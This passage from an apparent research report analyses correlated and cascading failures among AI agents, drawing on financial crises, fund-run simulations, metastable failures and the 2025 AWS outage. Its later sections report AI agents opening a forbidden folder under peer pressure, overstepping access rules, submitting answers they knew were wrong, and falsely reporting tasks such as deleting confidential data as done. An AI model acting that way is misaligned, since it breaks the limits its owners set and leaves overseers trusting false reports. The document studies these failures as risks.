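Finally, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, because a trade only changes who owns what. Some agent actions are just as easy to undo, such as an edit to a file with a full version history. But an email to a customer can't be unsent, and a deleted database can't be restored without a backup. Agents are more dangerous than traders wherever they have permission to take such irreversible steps, so the danger depends partly on what their owners allow. Even when actions are reversible, the rules for undoing them need to be set beforehand. On 6 May, uncertainty about which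 trades would stand was one reason firms were reluctant to buy, and CME Group afterwards asked for cancellation standards that everyone would know in advance.

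## When many agents make the same choice at once

On 6 May 2010, many trading firms stopped buying shares within minutes of one another because their programs, though written by different people, had similar rules about when to pause. AI agents could make much more similar choices, since thousands of them may be copies of one model, and most copies are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

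### Why copies act alike

A language model uses the text it is given to assign probabilities to what comes next. Anthropic points out that only three things distinguish one agent from another: the model, the software around it, and its context (the instructions and records it is working from). If all three are the same, so are the probabilities. The software usually picks each continuation with some randomness, so copies don't behave identically, but they choose from the same few likely options. Two people given the same job would bring different work experience and habits to it.

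In an early version of one experiment, Anthropic started 30 copies of an agent at the same moment and asked them to build a game. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code project, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop", though almost any name was allowed. In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

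Agents can cause harm when they all make the same choice about a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Requesting more often is a sensible way for a single agent to catch a free slot, but it stops working when every agent does it, and copies of one model are likely to think of it at the same time.

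The agents that all defected at the same moment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma had a similar problem. An agent may gain by cooperating for a while and then being the first to stop, but not if its copies stop at the same moment.

Anthropic picked these cases as illustrations and doesn't report how often its copies made different choices. The cases show that copies can make the same choice even when they have thousands of options, but a company would need to measure how often this happens to know how much it adds to its risk.

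### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 5% chance of failing on a given day. On average, 50 fail each day. How much the daily number varies around 50 depends on whether the agents tend to fail together.

Let *s*² be the variance of one agent's result, which measures how much it fluctuates. Let *r* be the correlation between two agents' results. It is 0 if one agent's failure says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share of *N* agents that fail is then

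*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

The variance of the number of failures is a sum in which each of the *N* agents contributes its variance, *s*², and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes its covariance, *rs*². Dividing this sum by *N*² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail.

For an agent that fails 5% of the time, *s*² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the agents are independent, *r* is 0 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.7 percentage points, or 7 agents. If *r* is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, or 120 agents. An average of 50 agents fail in both cases.

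Adding agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With a million independent agents, the standard deviation drops to 0.02 percentage points, but with *r* at 0.3 it stays at about 12. The failures of such agents fluctuate as much as those of about three independent agents (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3), however many the company adds.

The agents' failures can be correlated even if the agents don't influence each other. On any one day, each copy may succeed or fail independently, but if that day's work includes a kind of invoice the model handles poorly, every copy is more likely to fail. The correlation measures how much this shared chance of failure varies from day to day. The table shows three groups of 1,000 agents, and each group averages 50 failures a day.

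| Group | Most days | Other days | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | about 50 fail | almost never more than 75 | 0 |
| Frequent partial failure | none fail (17 days in 20) | about 333 fail (3 days in 20) | 0.3 |
| Rare total failure | about 35 fail (63 days in 64) | all 1,000 fail (1 day in 64) | 0.3 |

The last two groups have the same correlation but very different worst days, so *r* is only a rough guide to how bad things can get. A 30-day trial of the last group would have a 62% chance of missing a day when everything fails. If it did, the company would think its agents were better than they are.

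### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Similar strategies can together cause large losses even if nobody has copied anyone else's program. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost unusually large sums within days. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites the episode as a precedent for AI agents that manage money, because funds with similar positions all cut them at the same time.

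These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against shares rated as expensive. In the best-known explanation, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argue that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash for losses elsewhere. Selling the cheap shares lowered their prices, and buying back the expensive ones raised theirs, so every fund with similar positions lost money on both sides. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. Prices reversed at the end of the week, but funds that had already closed their positions couldn't benefit.

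Khandani and Lo inferred what had happened by simulating a typical strategy on past share prices, because they didn't have the funds' trading records. The original seller therefore remains a hypothesis. But the overlap between the funds' holdings explains why the losses were concentrated among them. Each fund could spread its money over hundreds of shares and still be poorly diversified, because other funds had chosen the same ones.

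### Whether different models think alike

If copies of one model are the problem, companies could use models from several developers. A more recent study co-written by Lo, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this would help. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied a share's true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, since agreement on that part is useful, and then measured how similar the rest was within each of the 21 pairs of models.

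Averaging over more models reduced the variance of this remainder only to about half that of a single model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 in the formula above. Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues doubt that buying from more developers would solve the problem.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Judging by the list of models, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same developer, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The pairs also aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest ones. But other measurements also suggest that different models make similar mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, which found about 60%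 agreement on wrong answers.

Agreement isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some of the traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The more language-model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, because they all bought when the price was below that value and sold when it was above.

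Then the researchers gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, whereas all of the models' orders had done so when the comments were neutral.

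The experiment shows how much damage shared false information can do in close to a worst case. The comments told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the traders were partly obeying instructions, and none of them had another source to check. Each market also contained only one kind of language model, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture of models would have reduced the damage.

### Thirty investors and one fund

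In the market simulation, the traders shared their information. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, studied a situation in which each investor also has to guess what the others will do. Fifty investors own a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

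where *θ* measures the strength of the fund's investments and *W* is the number who redeem. The factor 1.25 reflects the fund's losses when it has to sell assets quickly.

Suppose *θ* is 0.6. If nobody redeems, staying pays 1.2, so everyone should stay. If the 29 other active investors redeem, staying pays only 0.79, so the last one should redeem too. The break-even point is 20 redemptions. "Everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are therefore both equilibria, as they are whenever *θ* is between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range, redeeming is always better, and above it, staying is always better.

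Some of the experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for each action and adjusts it by trial and error. After 500,000 rounds of practice, all 30 Q-learning investors redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher.

The researchers then replaced the fund's steady payout of 2*θ* with a payout of 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, both before the adjustment for redemptions. The average payout was the same, but the Q-learning investors now all redeemed until *θ* reached about 0.85, a level at which staying would have paid more on average whatever the others did. At *θ* = 0.8, they took 1 when they could have averaged 1.6 by all staying.

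This happened because of how the programs learned. Each time staying pays nothing, a program cuts its score for staying by a tenth, so five such results in a row take the score from 1.6 to below 1. After that the program usually redeems, and because it rarely stays, its score for staying rarely gets corrected, even though it is too low. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. A lower learning rate delayed the problem but didn't remove it.

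The language-model investors behaved differently. The researchers made a separate request to DeepSeek's R1 model for each of the 30 investors, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. When only one answer made sense, all 30 gave it. Between 0.5 and 0.77, some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, some assumed either choice was equally likely, and some planned for the worst case. Adding the risk of a zero payout hardly changed their decisions, because they based them on average payouts.

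This is good evidence that copies don't always act alike. Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between requests tipped the model towards one of several reasonable arguments. But a branch name has no single right answer either, and most of Anthropic's agents still chose the same one. Perhaps copies agree when they can answer from habit and can differ when they have to reason at length about an evenly balanced problem, though neither experiment tested this.

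The investors became more consistent when each received a slightly different private estimate of *θ*. Each then reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and adopted the same kind of rule. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says this led the models to take the same action. But in the paper's own example, with *θ* at 0.55, 14 investors stayed and 16 redeemed, because they applied a shared rule to different estimates.

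The wording of the instructions also affected how many language-model investors redeemed. Fewer did when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors but kept the payoffs the same. They suspect that financial language made the model more cautious. If so, a developer who changes one sentence in a widely used investment agent's instructions could make thousands of clients more likely to sell.

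### Automated wealth management

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated agents that manage savings for many clients. Each agent forms opinions about 20 American shares, adjusts the client's holdings and follows automatic safety rules, such as selling when prices become more volatile. The agents are ordinary programs with fixed rules, but Kohli based the correlation between their opinions on studies of real language models.

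Two clients' agents may agree because all models have something in common or because both use the same provider, meaning the company that supplies the model. Kohli writes the correlation between their opinions as

(1 − *h*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*]

Here *h* is the share of the variation that comes from the client's own circumstances, *c* is the share of the rest that is common to all models, and *H* is the chance that two clients have the same provider. With *h* = 0.4, *c* = 0.48 and *H* = 0.66, the correlation is 0.49. Millions of clients then hold opinions as varied as those of about two independent investors. If clients were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, *H* would be close to zero, but the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

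These numbers depend on rough inputs. The value of *c* comes from Ross and colleagues, so the result doesn't independently confirm their finding. The value of *H* comes from general chatbot use, where one provider had an 80.5% share in September 2026. Spending is more evenly divided among companies that pay for access to models, which changes the figure to 2.7 investors.

Kohli also derives a multiplier for forced selling, in which safety rules trigger sales when prices drop, and those sales push prices down further. If the loop's feedback gain *κ* is below 1, the total drop is 1/(1 − *κ*) times the original. A gain of 0.5 doubles the drop, and a gain of 0.8 makes it five times as large.

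In the simulations, the gain was far too low for a runaway fall. Even when Kohli gave every agent a safety rule, removed the assumption that each further sale moves the price less, and let agents manage 20% of the market, the estimated gain was only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger. The agents could still cause large drops without reacting to one another, because many of them sold at the same time in response to the same news.

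The most surprising result is that model concentration made no detectable difference to the fall that agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. With agents managing 5% of the market, Kohli found that this fall was about 1.4%. Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones changed that fall by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. Shared opinions mostly led agents to sell one share and buy another, which moved individual prices but not the whole market, much as in August 2007. The market-wide selling came from the safety rules. When Kohli gave clients different thresholds for those rules, the worst falls shrank by about half.

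The result relies on opinions that mostly compare one share with another, but concentration matters a great deal when the shared mistake is to sell everything. In a separate test, Kohli made all the agents of one provider pessimistic for five days, as a corrupted news feed might. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it served 10%.

The simulated damage was also hard to see in ordinary statistics. With agents managing 15% of the market, yearly volatility was 19.7%, compared with 19.5% without them. But when Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10%, the market's fall from peak to trough was almost 9 percentage points deeper. In the replay of 2008, the fall was slightly shallower because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. These results come from one person's model, and there is little real trading by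 such agents to check them against. The model is more useful for showing which design choices might matter than for predicting the size of a crash.

### Speculators that learn to cooperate

Trading programs that act alike can also profit from it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the well-informed speculators in a standard market model with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs learned to earn more than competition would normally allow, without communicating or intending to collude. Prices then reflected less of what the speculators knew, which harms everyone who relies on those prices.

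The ECB summary contrasts the speculators, who reached an outcome that was good for all of them, with the Q-learning investors in the fund experiment, who got stuck in one that was bad for all of them. Both groups learned by trial and error, so a regulator can't tell from the learning method alone whether coordination will produce excess profits or a run on a fund.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), which covers later research by Dou and Goldstein, reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In a simple version, the speculators buy first, wait for these investors to push the price higher, and then sell to them. Each trade can look ordinary, so a regulator who examined one speculator at a time might find nothing wrong.

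### A warning from the Bank of England

Central banks have begun to take the risk seriously, although most of the evidence comes from simulations. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She thought this especially likely if the agents' objectives drift from their original ones or from those of public policy.

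She was describing a future risk. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which design features make agents herd.

In the Reuters article *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers presented the speech as a change of policy, writing that Breeden had signalled a need for bespoke regulation after years in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient. Breeden was more cautious in the speech itself, saying that the current rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones "may be needed".

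### How much variety helps

Agents in real use will have different instructions, records and clients, which should make them less alike than the copies in most of these experiments. The split between the 14 investors who stayed and the 16 who redeemed is a small example of how different information can lead agents that reason in the same way to make different choices. Different starting positions may also help. Ross and colleagues attribute much of the similarity among traders in their simulated market to their identical starting holdings, which made them run out of cash or shares at about the same time.

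Mixing models should help most when a fault is specific to one model or provider, and less when the models have learned the same habits or read the same false report. But even a modest reduction in correlation helps. In the example with 1,000 agents, lowering *r* from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation from about 12 percentage points to about 7, whereas adding another 1,000 agents would leave it almost unchanged.

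Differences between agents can also cause trouble. The cars in Hammond and colleagues' experiment blocked an emergency vehicle because their models had learned different conventions. In the fund experiment, disagreement between the language models prevented some complete runs on the fund, but it made redemptions harder to predict, and some investors left when all would have done better by staying. Kohli added random noise to each agent's opinions. At the highest noise level tested, agents replaced their clients' holdings about 11 times a year instead of once, which left clients worse off by the equivalent of more than 2% a year. The worst market falls also became 12% larger.

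Agents therefore need to agree on some things and differ on others. In the job queue, they would have benefited from a common rule, such as one request a minute, with each agent sending its request at a different second. Randomly varying how often each agent asked would have helped less, because the fastest agents could still have flooded the system.

No one has published a reliable estimate of *r* for AI agents in everyday use, and a figure from a quiet period could be too low for a crisis. The American shares in Kohli's data had an average correlation of 0.18 in calm markets and nearly 0.5 in turbulent ones. Agents might show a similar pattern. Their clients' circumstances differ on an ordinary day, but in a crisis the agents may all be reading the same news.

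## How a local fault spreads and outlasts its cause

In a cascade, one part fails and makes others fail. Copies of one model can also all fail on the same day without a cascade, because they face the same difficult invoice or read the same news. A cascade between AI agents can spread through load, when other agents have to take over a failed agent's work and become overloaded; through information, when they believe a false claim and pass it on; or through example, when they see an agent break a rule and do the same. Most of the evidence about load comes from banking and cloud computing, while the evidence about information and example comes from a few recent experiments with language models.

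### Losses that spread between banks

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that links between banks can make the banking system safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the loss. Economists had long disagreed about the effect of these links. Some argued that a bank with many creditors is less dangerous because each creditor loses only a little if the bank fails, while others saw every link as another path for trouble to spread.

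In the model, each bank owes money to other banks and to outsiders, such as depositors, whom it must pay first. Suppose there are five banks, each able to lose 10 and still pay everyone, and one loses 45. It absorbs 10 and falls 35 short on its debts to other banks. If it owes the other four equal amounts, each of them loses 8.75 and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes money only to the next, the whole 35 falls on one bank. That bank absorbs 10 and passes on 25, the next passes on 15, and the next passes on 5, which the last bank can absorb, so four of the five banks fail.

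A loss of 60 is more than the 50 that all five banks can absorb together. The table adds a third arrangement, in which two banks deal only with each other and the other three form a separate group. The loss hits one bank in the pair.

| How the banks are linked | Failures after a loss of 45 | Failures after a loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Each owes all the others | 1 | 5 |
| Ring | 4 | 5 |
| Separate groups of two and three | 2 | 2 |

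The fully linked network is the safest of the three when the loss is 45 but no better than the ring when it is 60. The difference depends on whether the loss exceeds the banks' combined spare money. If it doesn't, the links spread it thinly enough for every other bank to survive, but if it does, they cause every bank to fail. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) similarly reports that full connection is best if shocks are mostly small and no connection is best if large ones are likely.

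Separating the banks can leave depositors and other outside creditors with more of the loss, which the table doesn't show. When all five banks are linked, they absorb 50 of the 60 and outside creditors lose 10. When the loss hits the isolated pair, those two banks absorb only 20 and outside creditors lose 40.

When an agent crashes, all its work passes to the remaining agents, including the jobs it was handling well. This can do more damage than the spread of debt between banks, because a failing bank passes on only the loss it can't absorb. Suppose five agents each serve 30 customers an hour and could each serve 40. If one crashes, the other four can cope with 37.5 each. If two crash, the remaining three face 50 each. If that overload crashes them too, no customers are served, although three working agents could have served 120 of the 150 each hour.

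### Overload that keeps itself going

Overload can also continue long after its cause has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern "metastable failure". In the most common form, programs repeat requests that aren't answered in time.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Customers send 30 new requests per step, and their software repeats each request every four steps until an answer arrives. Normally, answers arrive before any repeats are sent. The table gives approximate figures for the period after a brief surge of customers has left a queue, when customers are again sending 30 new requests per step.

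| Requests in the queue | Wait for an answer | Times each request is sent | Requests arriving per step | Change in the queue per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 steps | 1 | 30 | −5 |
| 210 | 6 steps | 2 | 60 | +25 |
| 350 | 10 steps | 3 | 90 | +55 |

A queue of 70 requests clears by itself, but a queue of 210 makes each customer's software send its request twice. The repeats lengthen the queue, which causes more repeats. The server then spends at least half its time answering requests it has already answered, even though nothing is broken and it has more than enough capacity for what customers want.

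The loop between the Amazon booksellers had the same feedback gain at any price, but the gain in this loop depends on the length of the queue, so testing the server with small surges would reveal no problem. Recovery is also harder than prevention, because while each request is sent twice, the queue shrinks only if customers send fewer than 17.5 new requests per step. On a normal day, the server easily handles 30.

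Each program in the loop is designed to keep the service running. The customers' software repeats requests in case one got lost, and the server answers everything it receives. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures generally arise this way, from parts that would each restore order on their own but disturb one another when combined. In their simulation, limiting the number of repeats isn't enough to remove the danger, but making each pause between repeats longer than the last does remove it. Having the server answer new requests before repeated ones can also remove it.

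In another failure, the number of active servers at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users kept rising and falling, which didn't look like overload. Something similar happened in the earlier example, where two agents started and stopped a spare server.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. It studies 22 cases at 11 organisations and concludes that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade. Repeated requests sustained the failure in more than half of the cases. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly. These figures describe severe outages, since companies rarely publish reports on small ones. Many reports were also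 vague, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures qualified.

They also explain why companies knowingly run systems that can fail like this. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache fails at that rate, the database suddenly gets ten times the requests it can handle. But if the company didn't rely on the cache, it would have to buy much more equipment or turn away most of its customers.

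Brooker (2021) recommended the original paper in a review on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research were already familiar with such problems before they had this name.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents out computers and software services, and a large share of the world's apps and websites run on them. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at its Northern Virginia site disrupted many of these apps and websites for more than 14 hours. The outage began when two automated processes interfered with each other over a shared record. The programs involved followed fixed rules and none contained a language model, but AI agents can also interfere with each other in this way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in unusual detail.

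DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through a directory entry that lists its network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans for such entries, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry them out. The copies work independently so the system keeps running if one fails.

One Enactor, A, confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor, B, quickly applied the latest one to every entry and then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At about the same moment, A reached the DynamoDB entry. Its earlier check was now out of date, so it did not stop A from writing its old plan over B's new one. B's clean-up then deleted A's plan because it was old,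 which removed every address from the entry and left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from repairing them.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* traces the start of the outage to all three Enactors competing for access, whereas AWS describes an interaction between two. The accounts are compatible if the third Enactor contributed to A's delay. In either case, both rules made sense, because a program should check that its plan is new before applying it, and the system has to delete old plans.

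The entry went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the source within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The outage would have lasted less than three hours if the damage had ended when its cause was fixed, but the recovery prolonged it.

AWS also rents out virtual servers, which run on its physical machines. A manager program has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes, using DynamoDB. During the outage these check-ins failed, and the manager's registrations of the machines gradually expired. Virtual servers already running carried on, but unregistered machines couldn't take new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the manager had so many machines to register again that registrations timed out before it could complete them, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering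 from it. At 4:14 a.m., after several other attempts, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's computers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. the manager had registered every machine.

The new virtual servers then needed network settings, but the program that distributes those settings had a large backlog. A separate system tests whether servers are healthy before sending customers' traffic to them. It tested servers whose settings hadn't arrived, so healthy equipment failed the test and went out of service. The equipment then passed the next test and came back. This switching overloaded the testing system, and its delays triggered a safety feature that took more equipment out of service. Engineers turned that feature off at 9:36 a.m., which solved this part of the problem.

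AWS's account doesn't use the term "metastable failure". Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced it, said three days after the outage that he wouldn't be surprised if one had been partly responsible (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*). The manager's queue fits the description well, because it kept failing after the database had returned and recovered only when engineers reduced the load. The blank directory entry doesn't fit, because it would have stayed broken however few customers had tried to use it.

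AWS was familiar with metastable failures, but that didn't prevent the outage. Charapko says AWS has a dedicated team working on them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, May 2025), a paper on Amazon's research site, had already proposed models and simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. Such a model covers only the loops that somebody thinks to include. After the outage, AWS said it would build additional tests of the manager's recovery process.

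AI agents could easily repeat Enactor A's mistake. A coding agent that reads a shared file, spends five minutes planning and then saves its own version may be relying on outdated information. Even if it reads the file again just before saving, another agent might change the file in between. The reliable solution is for the shared system to reject any change based on an old version. AI agents also repeat failed requests. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents that asked for a slot 30 times a second flooded the system, even though they could reason about why a request had failed, which the AWS programs couldn't.

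### False claims and missing facts

During the outage, AWS's customer support site failed for a different reason. AWS had built the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with wrong information, so the site turned legitimate customers away. A part that returns wrong information can do more damage than one that stops, because other parts continue to rely on it.

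Language models can be similarly trusting, as the Sonnet models were in Anthropic's test with four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Each agent made between ten and fifteen decisions, and the sources' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted an honest one. A simple rule of ignoring any source that two others had contradicted would have identified the liar. But Anthropic never told the agents that a source might be unreliable, and most models didn't infer this well enough to match that rule, though newer models came closer.

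Agents can also give too little weight to a true claim. Most did so in Anthropic's groups of four, where the decisive facts were scattered among the members. Across 400 episodes per model, no model except Mythos 5 was right more than 36% of the time, while a coin toss would have been right half the time. Every agent could confirm the shared facts, which made the wrong answer look well supported. Anthropic notes that human groups behave similarly, with people keeping unshared facts to themselves or dropping them once the others seem to agree.

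Making agents more sceptical in general can't fix both problems, because they would resist the liar but also be more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. People avoid this by trusting selectively, for example by checking a source's reputation or asking what it has to gain. Anthropic found that its models understood these ideas in the abstract but didn't apply them without prompting.

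Neither test shows how far a false claim would travel, because no agent passed the lie on to a further group. A claim's reach depends on how many others hear it from each believer and how readily they accept it. Suppose every agent that believes a claim repeats it to three others who haven't heard it. If each of them has a 30% chance of believing it, one believer produces 0.9 new believers on average, and the claim dies out after convincing about ten agents. If the chance is 40%, the average is 1.2, and the claim can spread through a group of any size. A modest improvement in judgement or a smaller audience can therefore stop a rumour from spreading widely. A shared notice board makes rumours harder to contain, because one false post reaches every agent without anyone repeating it.

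### Copying colleagues

An agent may also change its behaviour because of what other agents do, even when nobody tries to persuade it. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point, where he is a research engineer. The company put an agent on a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder, but the agent needed a file from that folder to write its report. To obey the rule, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board of messages that the researchers had written in advance for ten fictitious teammates.

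In the main experiment, the teammates first agreed to follow the rule. Some then announced that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to join them. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four, and 98% with eight.

Open persuasion had the opposite effect. In a separate series, the agent broke the rule 33% of the time without any pressure. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and that several of them had already read the file, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and to 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour. Laurmaa suggests that a colleague who argues for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as a source of pressure than one who changes sides and so seems to have learned something new.

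That explanation is plausible, but the article describes no condition in which teammates quietly opened the folder without first promising not to, so it is unclear whether their change of mind mattered or just the number of rule-breakers. The agent may also have made a reasonable inference. When it gave a reason for opening the folder, it cited an unverified message saying the restriction had been lifted. Eight colleagues changing their behaviour would make such a message more believable, so part of the effect may be misplaced trust in the message rather than imitation.

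The agent never mentioned a teammate in the more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, and it gave no explanation for about 90% of them. The researchers could detect the influence only because they could compare hundreds of runs that differed only in the teammates' messages. By contrast, one of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, wrote that its peers were already breaking the rule it was about to break.

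It is unclear from the results whether one violation would set off a chain of others. In an earlier series, a single reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. If ten real colleagues each became 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, one violation would lead to 1.5 more on average, a feedback gain of 1.5. In the main experiment, eight reversals added 54 points, or a little under 7 each, for a gain of about 0.7 with the same ten colleagues. These crude estimates fall on either side of 1, the gain above which a chain grows and below which it dies out. Laurmaa reports that messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, so such a chain is at least possible.

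Check Point had also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An undecided agent is the easiest to influence, whereas one that almost never breaks a rule might hardly react to its teammates. The company tested only one model, which the article doesn't name. It also sells software that blocks agents from taking forbidden actions, and promotes it at the end of the article. That is a reason to wait for independent confirmation, although a company that only wanted to alarm customers would be unlikely to have stressed that direct persuasion backfired.

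Open claims about what others think can still mislead a model on questions of fact. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, a forum post, summarises a paper from Waterloo with 22,500 trials. The researchers gave a model a problem with a checkable answer and told it that other named models had agreed on a wrong one, though no other models were running. According to the post, the model worked out the right answer in its notes and then submitted the wrong one. Check Point's agent held out better when teammates pressed it, perhaps because it had an explicit rule to fall back on.

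### Six agents and twenty researchers

Each of these experiments isolated one influence on one agent or a small group. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead let six agents run in a laboratory for two weeks and watched what went wrong. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and email account, and could rewrite its own memory and instructions. The agents talked to their owners and to one another on two chat servers, one for each model. Twenty researchers also talked to the agents, and the organisers encouraged these researchers to try to break them, for example by impersonating an owner or exhausting an agent's resources.

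In one of the eleven case studies, agents relayed messages to each other in a loop for at least nine days. Like the exchange between FrescoBot and Mathbot on Wikipedia, such a loop doesn't grow if every message prompts exactly one reply, but it keeps using paid computing time until a person or a limit stops it. In other cases, agents consumed resources without control or left a service unable to respond. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another.

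Some agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. In one kind of false report, an agent claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A second agent that relied on such a report would act on a false claim, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

One clear example is enough to show that these failures are possible, but the study can't show how often they would happen in ordinary use. People started most of the agents' actions, often to cause trouble, and several agents had far more freedom on their machines than a careful company would allow. The software for scheduled tasks also failed frequently. Even when told to work independently, the agents usually waited for instructions. Agents that took more initiative might start more loops on their own, or they might notice and end them sooner.

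Some of the researchers' attacks failed. Agents refused to help fake an email, for example, and in one case they coordinated over a suspicious request. Warnings can therefore spread between agents through the same channels as bad habits, but six agents and so few cases are not enough to show which spreads more easily.

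## Why the cause of a group failure is hard to find

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what had caused a failure because they had planted the cause. After an ordinary failure, someone has to work backwards from the damage to find which agent caused the group to fail, and at which step. This is called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding, in the transcript of a failed run, the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. This definition assumes that a single step is to blame, which is often untrue of a group.

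### Two errors, one failure

Under the usual counterfactual test, a step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The test works well when one agent makes one mistake, but it can fail when there are two mistakes.

Suppose a company's agents send a parcel abroad. One writes the wrong street on the label, and another books a courier that doesn't serve the country. Correcting only the label doesn't help because the courier still can't deliver, and correcting only the booking sends the parcel to the wrong street. A test that corrects one error at a time would therefore classify neither as decisive, even though nothing else went wrong.

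Suppose one agent lists a £40 product at £4, and a second agent, whose job is to check prices, approves it. Correcting either error would have kept the wrong price from reaching customers, so both errors count as decisive.

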